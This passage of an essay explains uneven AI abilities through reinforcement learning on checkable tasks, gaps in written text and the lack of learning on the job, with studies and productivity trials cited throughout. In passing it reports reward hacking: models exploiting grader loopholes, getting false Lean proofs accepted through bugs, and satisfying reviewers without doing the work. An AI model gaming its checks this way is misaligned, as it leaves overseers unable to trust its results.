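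Developers have several ways around this, all with drawbacks. They can discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keep sampling until they have enough mixed ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this led to the fastest learning but took 3.5 times as many samples. Developers can also use bigger groups. At a 99% success rate, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a failure, but it requires eight times as many samples. *Gradient Starvation* proposes giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. An all-correct group then changes the model, but only by reinforcing what it already does.

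Groups without any signal are common. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had attempted 64 times each, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. As a model improves, more of its groups become all correct. *AAPO* (2025) found that the share of answers with no advantage rose significantly in the later steps of training.

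Agents' successes cluster on certain tasks, which makes this worse. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed two thirds of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, and it would have learned almost nothing from those if it had been trained on them.

Developers may also stop training on a task long before the model can do it reliably. Around the start of 2026, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people who build or use training tasks. One suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. A model that succeeds 70% of the time gets eight attempts in a row right only 6% of the time. Training on the harder tasks may well improve its performance on the easier one too, but the method doesn't ensure this.

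So RLVR can help explain why models improved early in mathematics and why their reliability lagged. Training on checkable answers helps a model go from succeeding occasionally to succeeding often, but it helps much less in getting the model to succeed every time.

### Which tasks laboratories choose

Far more tasks can be checked automatically than labs train models on. In an April 2026 talk, Karpathy therefore added a second condition, explaining models' uneven abilities by whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy, 2026). For example, he attributed GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to somebody at OpenAI deciding to add a lot of chess data to pretraining, though some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress.

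To train an agent, a laboratory needs an environment (software the agent can act in), tasks, and a program that grades the results. For example, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to make a table of revenue by region. The grader would compare the agent's table with a reference solution.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and code came first. Mathematics tasks were cheap to make, since most need only a question and an answer, with no environment. Code was worth a lot of money, and training on it had already produced clear gains. By the time of the interviews, the growth was in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder of a company that builds environments said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This roughly fits the order in which abilities arrived.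 Olympiad mathematics came in 2025, followed by coding agents that Karpathy rarely had to correct from December 2025, while office work was still patchy in early 2026.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complicated software task occasionally costs $20,000. SemiAnalysis put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, and one interviewee had heard of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. For comparison, the training company Mechanize estimated that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task.

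The laboratories' total spending is harder to determine. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecast three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave the total well short of $1 billion. Wing VC is not a neutral source, because it is an investor in a company that makes environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Both figures are small compared with the about $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

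Judging by cost alone, then, laboratories could afford tasks for many more kinds of work. The interviewees were more worried about quality. If a grader has a loophole, the model learns to use it. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of revision, and managing large numbers of expert contractors and checking their work is difficult.

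By November 2026, at least some developers had enough tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers had 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks but used only 30,509 of those tasks, chosen according to how much the model was learning from them. Most of the environments they built themselves were in finance, scientific research and machine learning, because the team knew those subjects. They added simulations and office tasks to broaden the model's abilities, and report that making environments suitable for the model to learn from took significant work.

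A model's strengths therefore depend partly on who built its training tasks and what those people happened to know. Bookkeeping answers, for example, are inherently no harder to check than answers in quantitative finance.

### The cost of saying what counts as success

Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. Jay Kruer disputes this sort of optimism in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, an essay from September 2026, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He argues that describing a task precisely enough to check the result can take far more work than doing it.

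Chip design is Kruer's main example. A typical processor project has about three times as many engineers working on specification and testing as on design, and the ratio is occasionally five to one. In many projects, people also discover what they want only while building it, so they have to keep rewriting the specification. Very few people are expert both in a field such as insurance or nursing and in writing rigorous specifications.

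Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case. The statement of the theorem is already a complete specification, and mathematicians have examined it for decades. Lean's developers designed it to reject invalid proofs, but bugs in Lean have let models get false proofs accepted. Independent checkers, like those used on the Riemann proof, reduce this risk. Almost no office work has a comparable specification or checker.

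Karpathy gives an example of the problem from a small app that turned restaurant menus into pictures. Users logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe. The agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used two different addresses might not get what they had paid for. A test with a single address would have passed, and a programmer would have to anticipate the mistake to write a test that caught it.

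Kruer's chip figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Kruer calls the three-to-one ratio anecdotal, and chip companies test much more thoroughly than most people would check a slide deck, because a faulty chip is a disaster.

The more important reply is that laboratories can spread the cost. A company that wants one report may find it cheaper to write the report than to specify it. But a laboratory that pays $2,000 for a training task can have a model attempt it many times, and everyone who later uses the model benefits. This works only if what the model learned transfers to other companies' reports, which have different data and different unwritten rules. Kruer doubts that it does, and thinks models do well only on tasks very close to the ones they trained on.

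Human review is an alternative to a specification, but it is slow, and a model can learn to satisfy a reviewer without doing the job well. Judging by DeepSeek's experience with learned rewards, a model could learn to satisfy a panel of models in the same way. These problems are consistent with the checking explanation as an account of the past, and the effort of writing specifications helps explain why most office work lagged. But that effort is also evidence against Wei's forecast that AI will solve anything people can measure, or at least against the idea that people will soon be able to measure most work.

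### Why easy-to-check visual questions still go wrong

The coffee mugs are a more direct problem for this explanation, because a program can check a count instantly. The ropes and tangles in Zhang and colleagues' test are even better suited to training, because a program could generate any number of them along with the answers. These tasks meet at least the first four of Wei's conditions, yet even the best model failed most of that test in July 2026, when models were already resolving open problems in mathematics.

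Karpathy argues that models fail some simple questions because laboratories had little reason to train them on such questions. Models used to be notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but they no longer do this. In April 2026 Karpathy gave a newer example. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, leading models might recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

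This is plausible, but no result could count against it if every success is taken to show that laboratories cared and every failure that they didn't. It needs separate evidence about what the laboratories trained on, such as which training environments they bought. A direct test would be to train a model on generated pictures of ropes and tangles and then give it new ones. If it still failed after a lot of training, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps how the model processes images. Fixing a model's answer to one well-known question, such as the "strawberry" question, is much weaker evidence, because the model can learn that answer alone.

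Another possible reply is that, because of GRPO's arithmetic, a model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers, however easy the answers are to check. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on most kinds of task in Zhang and colleagues' test, so it might not have succeeded often enough to start learning.

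The test is too small to settle this, since a model with a 3% success rate would get all five pictures of a given kind wrong 86% of the time. Developers could also begin with easier pictures, such as a rope with a single crossing, and add crossings as the model improved. The interviewees recommended this kind of gradual increase in difficulty.

Still, reinforcement learning needs some early successes, which in mathematics came from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones. Pretraining helps less with a task like following a rope through a tangle, because people have written far fewer step-by-step accounts of how to do it.

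## Second explanation: written text teaches reasoning and leaves out much else

People write out a great deal of reasoning. Textbooks work through examples line by line, students post solutions online, and programmers explain bugs to each other. But hardly anyone writes down how they knew that a client's silence meant trouble. Supporters of the second explanation think this difference accounts for the order in which models acquired their abilities. In their view, pretraining gave models most of what they needed to reason, so a little reinforcement learning was enough to bring out that ability. Reinforcement learning had less to bring out in perception, movement and the unwritten parts of a job, because pretraining had taught models much less about them.

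### What base models can solve with enough attempts

If a base model can already reason, it should solve hard problems given enough attempts, even if most fail. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing base models with the same models after RLVR. Most came from Alibaba's publicly downloadable Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The main measure, on six sets of mathematics problems, was pass@k, the share of problems a model solved at least once in k attempts.

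The trained models did better on the first attempt, in one comparison by nearly 30 points. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up on every set and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level math and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in tests of code and of math problems with pictures.

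Training can make a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves problem X on 20% of attempts and problem Y on 1%. Training might raise its success rate on X to 80% but lower its rate on Y to zero, because it never happened to solve Y during training.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| X, single attempt | 20% | 80% |
| Y, single attempt | 1% | 0% |
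| Average pass@1 | 10.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Researchers call this sharpening. The model becomes more likely to use its best methods and less likely to try others. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model imitates worked solutions written by a stronger model, instead raised the score at every number of attempts. Models therefore seemed to learn new methods from written solutions, while RLVR mostly made them use the methods they already had.

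### The problem of lucky answers

A base model can also reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore counted a solution only if its steps were also right. Another language model judged the steps several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

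By this stricter count, the trained model outperformed its base model on AIME problems from two years, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on easier problem sets. The trained model did not improve on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues think this is because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics.

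Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They took the school-level problems that the base model had solved, but in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 out of 25, at least one solution was valid. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, though that is too small a sample to show much. Base models also overtook trained ones on code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So lucky answers probably inflate the base models' AIME scores, but they don't account for the whole result.

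### Whether longer training adds anything new

Some researchers replied that the models had not been trained for long enough. In May 2025 a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA published ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that this lastingly expanded what the model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while progress levelled off on others.

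The same team then found that gains stopped after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted them by raising the number of attempts at each problem from 16 to 512. According to their mathematical analysis, each round of training makes the right answers it sampled more probable, but can make right answers it did not sample less probable. With hundreds of attempts, training misses fewer right answers.

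*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage to training on problems the model can already solve. Suppose the model gets a problem right once in eight attempts. If that reflects its true success rate, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the paper's model improved its pass@1 on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

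During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it stopped solving a larger number, so the total fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These problems still changed the model because the method penalises wrong answers even when the whole group is wrong. A fall in pass@256 is therefore weak evidence that training taught a model nothing.

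In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what was in the models' pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training tiny models from scratch on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems that take two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems of 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, even on problems with as many as 20.

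Another of their experiments changed the setting of the stories, much as one might move a problem from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to the new setting when simple examples in that setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but it succeeded even on the hardest problems when they made up 1%. This supports the second explanation more directly than the pass@k comparison does, because reinforcement learning could extend what the model had learned in pretraining but needed a small amount of relevant text to start from.

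Developers can supply that start on purpose. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added about 20 worked solutions from a stronger model before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point.

### Steering a base model to reason

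In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model could reason well if it were told which kind of step to take next.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in reasoning models' written work into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking, based on the models' internal activity. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the base model produce that kind of step when added to its internal activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, software uses the reasoning model's activity to determine the kind of step and applies the matching vector to the base model.

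For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between base model and reasoning model, while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The largest base model scored 69.5% on school mathematics problems, its hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone, so the gains depended on the vectors' particular directions. For four models trained by distillation, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average.

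The title overstates the evidence. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the tokens the reasoning model chose, so the vectors may carry some of that model's skill. They tested only mathematics, and on harder problems the largest hybrid closed at most about 60% of the gap. For a model trained on written demonstrations before reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 20% of the gap, similar to the results for distilled models. Commercial reasoning models may well resemble that model, since their developers also combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

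### What later work adds

By the end of 2026, most direct comparisons still found that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing skill easier to use. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from. It split each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five still counted after Yang ran them again or read the solutions.

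These models did become more accurate on problems within their range. Sixteen of the 20 started from models that nearly always finished in time, and all 16 became more accurate on physics, although physics made up very little of their known training. But every starting model in Yang's study could already write long chains of reasoning, so reinforcement learning had less to add than it would with an ordinary base model.

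The same seems to hold for facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models recalled trivia much more easily after reinforcement learning, but their advantage over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training apparently made stored facts easier to retrieve.

Other results suggest the opposite. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to answer questions by searching through documents solved more of them with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports higher scores at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. Evidence from inside the models is mixed too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the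 Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no change in how a small model represents arithmetic errors, but the model's accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points, so there was little change to explain.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple steps the base model can already take, which the model then combines into solutions it could not reach before. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time, even though no single step is new. Something like this must apply to the Riemann proof, since no realistic number of attempts by a base model would produce 17 million valid lines of Lean.

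The claim that base models already had the ability to reason is therefore well supported for individual steps and short problems, but misleading for long ones. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none used the models that produced the 2026 proofs.

### Moravec's paradox

The idea that text leaves out much of what people can do builds on an observation much older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could barely give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

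Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at it. Seeing feels easy because people don't notice the enormous amount of work their brains do. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still rather bad at it, which on this view makes mathematics seem harder than it is.

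Ege Erdil applied the argument to present AI in an essay for Epoch AI in January 2025. Evolution has refined human perception and movement for a very long time, so they are harder for a machine to match than mathematics, which people do clumsily. AI should therefore overtake people at abstract reasoning well before it can do many ordinary jobs, which also draw on the older abilities. The events of 2026 fit this order, with AI proving famous theorems while robots still failed at most household tasks.

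Moravec's argument also helps explain what written text leaves out, although it was not about text and the paradox held in 1988 for programs that had no training data. People cannot easily describe abilities that evolution has made automatic, so these abilities are also missing from what they write. For example, someone can explain long division to a child but cannot explain how to recognise a grandmother's face. Know-how that people can use but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge.

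Abilities that evolved long ago seem to be hard for AI mainly when good training data is also missing. Recognising faces is an ancient ability, yet computers have become very good at it. Engineers had huge collections of photographs labelled with the right names, so nobody had to describe the skill in words.

### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) extends the argument from seeing and moving to thinking. The title refers to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from the behaviour they leave on record. It is an analogy with the dark matter that astronomers cannot see but infer from its gravity. For example, a finished report usually doesn't show the moment when its author realised that the first draft answered the wrong question.

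The paper gives several reasons why such functions leave so little trace. Some happen only in a person's head, such as recognizing that a problem is beyond one's ability. Some happen only once, such as a flash of insight. Others happen in private conversation, which rarely reaches the internet. The paper names six domains.

| Function | What a person does | The problem in AI, according to the paper |
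|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Judges what they can do, and tracks whether the work is going well | Models consistently overestimate their abilities |
| Cognitive flexibility | Changes approach when the rules change or a method fails | Models repeat a failing approach despite clear feedback |
| Lifelong learning | Keeps picking up skills and adjusting them | Models need retraining to take in new information |
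| Abductive reasoning | Leaps from observations to a new explanation | Such leaps are rare, so little data captures them |
| Social and common-sense reasoning | Predicts how objects and other people will behave | Models' picture of the world is incomplete or wrong |
| Emotional intelligence | Recognises feelings and responds suitably | Some replies have been tone-deaf or manipulative |

In their main example, they asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a small web app for practising chess positions in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for the board and its draggable pieces, but usually filled the app with invalid positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already imported a chess library that could have caught this error, but kept inventing positions instead,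 even after repeated feedback. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have tried out the puzzles.

To check whether developers were measuring the missing functions, Mineault and colleagues reviewed the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used an existing scheme that sorts mental functions into those AI does well, those with partial progress and those researchers have rarely explored. Nearly all the benchmarks tested functions with partial progress. Two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests cooperation with users in customer support. A language model assigned the categories, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern.

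They propose collecting three kinds of data and training models on them:

- Estimates of what people were thinking. Psychologists build mathematical models of how people plan or make decisions and fit them to records of behaviour, which gives values for hidden steps such as the options someone considered.
- Traces of people at work, including where they look, how they move the mouse and what they say when asked to think aloud.
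- Brain recordings made while people perform tasks that rely heavily on the six functions. Existing large recordings mostly concern vision and language.

As a first milestone, they suggest about 500 hours of such data before anyone decides whether to collect much more.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would work. They cite small studies in which training on brain activity improved audio and video models, but nobody has shown that it helps a language model judge its own limits better. A more basic difficulty is that developers have already found another way to teach some unrecorded processes. Public code mostly shows finished programs, not the hours of running, failing and trying something else, but coding agents became good at that process because they could practise on tasks with automatic tests. A model can therefore learn a skill that is missing from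 its training text if it can practise it. The missing text matters most where practice is also impractical, such as in reading a client's mood.

### A model that learned only from solved puzzles

Imitation can leave surprising gaps even when the training data is plentiful and free of mistakes. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrated this with the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

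Bhatia encoded the puzzle in 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop for "solved". A "sentence" lists the 16 squares of the starting board, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop. An ordinary program solved a million randomly scrambled boards and wrote out its solutions this way. Bhatia then trained a small model, with the same general design as ChatGPT's, only on these sentences to predict the next symbol.

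The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, almost always with exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

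The cause was the choice of starting boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million examples probably started from none of these. Every solution passes through a board with one move left, so the model had in a sense seen the easy position many times. But that position had always come after a long series of moves from a scrambled start, and what the model learned did not carry over to a sentence that began with it.

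A person who can solve a scrambled board can also finish one with a single tile out of place, because they are aiming at a goal. The model had instead learned which moves usually come next in solutions of a certain kind, but nobody could have known that from its results on random boards alone.

Written text may have a similar bias. People write about problems they find worth explaining, so a textbook covers integrals but not how to count the mugs in its illustration. The comparison is limited because large models train on far more varied data and can then learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Bhatia's gap also looks simple to close by adding easy boards to the training set, but someone has to notice it first, and people don't think to test what they find trivial.

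### Pictures are plentiful, but visual failures remain

Missing data does not easily explain why models are weak at vision. The internet has an enormous number of pictures and videos, and developers train on many of them. Yet even the best models failed most of the ActiveVision test, whose tasks involve ropes and tangles.

The natural reply is that pictures don't record how anyone looked at what they show. A photograph of a tangled rope might be captioned "old rope on a dock", but neither the photograph nor the caption records the path a person's eyes would take to find out which end goes where. Models usually lost track of the rope within the first step or two, as one would expect if they had never learned how to trace it. Mineault and colleagues think eye-tracking could help here. Their paper lists basic visual perception among the functions AI has mastered, which seems to conflict with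 these failures, but it puts visual attention, eye movements and visual reasoning among those with only partial progress.

Video has similar gaps. A film of someone folding a shirt shows their hands but not how hard they grip or what the person feels when the cloth starts to slip. That may be one reason years of online video have not produced a competent household robot.

The reply would be too convenient if its supporters could blame any failure on an unrecorded process. A rival account is that the model loses fine detail when software converts a picture into tokens, so more data of any kind would help little. Researchers could test Karpathy's account by training a model on generated rope pictures. They could test the reply too by training a second copy on the same pictures with the path traced step by step. If the second copy became much better than the first at following new ropes, the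 missing record of how people follow a rope by eye would be a good explanation.

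## Third explanation: models do not learn on the job

Supporters of the third explanation think models' main weakness is that they lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release. A new employee usually works out within a few months what a particular client's silence means, though no textbook explains it. A model without continual learning starts every job with as little information about the employer as it had on the first day, so it does an employee's work poorly. It can still be excellent at a problem that comes with everything needed to solve it, such as a mathematical conjecture.

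### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this case in June 2025, after spending, by his estimate, over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his show. He wanted models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These short language tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The bigger problem was that the models never got better at the tasks. Rewriting the instructions produced far less improvement than he saw in his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked.

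Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has also never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each office task to automate white-collar work within five years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand a client as well after six months as a human editor would, though he shortened his forecasts considerably in November 2026.

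A later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that if the laboratories were close to building something that learns as people do, they would not need to train so many separate skills into models before release. On this view, the training environments for expense reports and customer records are a substitute for learning on the job.

### What a model keeps between sessions

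Developers stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change those parameters, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. If every conversation did change the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its earlier training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that a model that kept learning could also drift away from the version its developers tested before release.

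Anything else the model needs to know about a job has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take as input at once. Models learn quickly from this text. Patel found that once he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay himself, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became good. But its parameters had not changed, so the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

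Developers have two main ways to carry information from one session to the next. In one, the model writes notes or a summary, which software adds to the start of the next session. In the other, called retrieval, software stores past conversations in a database and searches it for relevant passages. Chatbots that seem to remember their users rely on one of these methods. Either way, the model, like the next saxophone student, has only a written record of the earlier experience.

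### Six months of editing for one client

Suppose someone who makes two videos a week hires a human editor and also sets up an AI agent to do the same work. Each video produces 200,000 tokens of transcripts, drafts and comments, and the model's context window holds a million tokens. After six months, about 50 videos have produced ten million tokens, but the window has room for only the last five videos.

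| Point in the job | Human editor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| First afternoon: the client says the opening drags and recuts it | Compares the two versions and cuts the next scene better | Does the same, because both versions are in the window |
| The window fills up | Remembers the recut and roughly why it worked | Keeps a note that the client likes fast openings, but loses both versions and the reason, which was that the guest had repeated a story |
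| Second month: an interview has a slow middle | Recognises the same problem in a new place | Searches the notes for "middle" and misses the one about openings |
| Fourth month: the client decides that the openings are now too fast | Adjusts | Has notes that contradict each other and may follow the old one |
| Sixth month | Works faster and has a better eye | Has a long file of notes and the same editing skill as on the first day |

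Even if every note in this example were accurate, the agent would still lack most of what the editor learned. Patel describes a real case from programming, in which Claude Code often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work because its summary of the session left out why the change had been necessary.

This problem is much less serious in mathematics. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, a later session can use it without any record of the failed attempts. The files therefore preserve most of what matters, whereas nobody has an equally good way to write down a client's taste. Alpöge also guided Claude throughout the months of work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a person who is there throughout can supply what the model has lost.

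### Sutskever's version

Patel's complaint is about learning after release. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, thinks that models also learn poorly during training. He told Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Sutskever asks listeners to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that excels in contests may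 introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Sutskever thinks evolution probably gave people a head start in sight and movement, as Moravec's argument implies. That may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning than models do. Part of it may be a sense of how well things are going, which lets a learner driver notice a bad turn without waiting for a test result.

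He has ideas about the missing principle but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot test them. SSI, which has raised $3 billion, also has a commercial interest in the claim that current methods are not enough.

Patel's and Sutskever's versions suggest different remedies. Better notes might be enough if models only lack memory, but if models draw the wrong lessons from experience, the notes will preserve those lessons.

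### Tests of memory and tasks without context

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, with up to ten points for each. GPT-4, from 2023, got four points for mathematics and none for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5, from 2025, got ten for mathematics and seven for reasoning about new problems. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability the paper illustrates with requests such as summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

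The zero partly depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. An employer would care only whether they work. The paper argues that long contexts will not be enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information, but its scores do not test this.

Time horizons also leave out what people learn at work. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both agents and the people it hires, so it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR would count fixing a bug as a two-hour task if a newcomer would need two hours, even if the program's maintainer could do it in 20 minutes. The rapid growth in time horizons therefore shows that models are getting better at a newcomer's work, as Patel's argument would predict.

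### Experienced developers on their own code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, came closer to testing the explanation. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On those tasks, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

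AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One said the AI acted like a new contributor to the project. Another said it didn't know that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. Both comments fit the third explanation. But Becker and colleagues also found evidence for causes less related to learning, including the size of the projects, the developers' overconfidence in the tools and the unreliability of the AI's code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

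METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers this very weak evidence of the size of the speedup and thinks the estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up.

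The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes what the tools can do. The newer result also weakens the third explanation, because the models' parameters were fixed in both trials. Any improvement must have come from better models, better software around them or more skilful users.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates a larger effect. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

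Models that do not learn on the job can therefore still be very useful to people who already know a project. But in METR's trials an experienced developer chose each task and judged the result, so the trials do not show that an agent could take over from that developer.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining as substitutes

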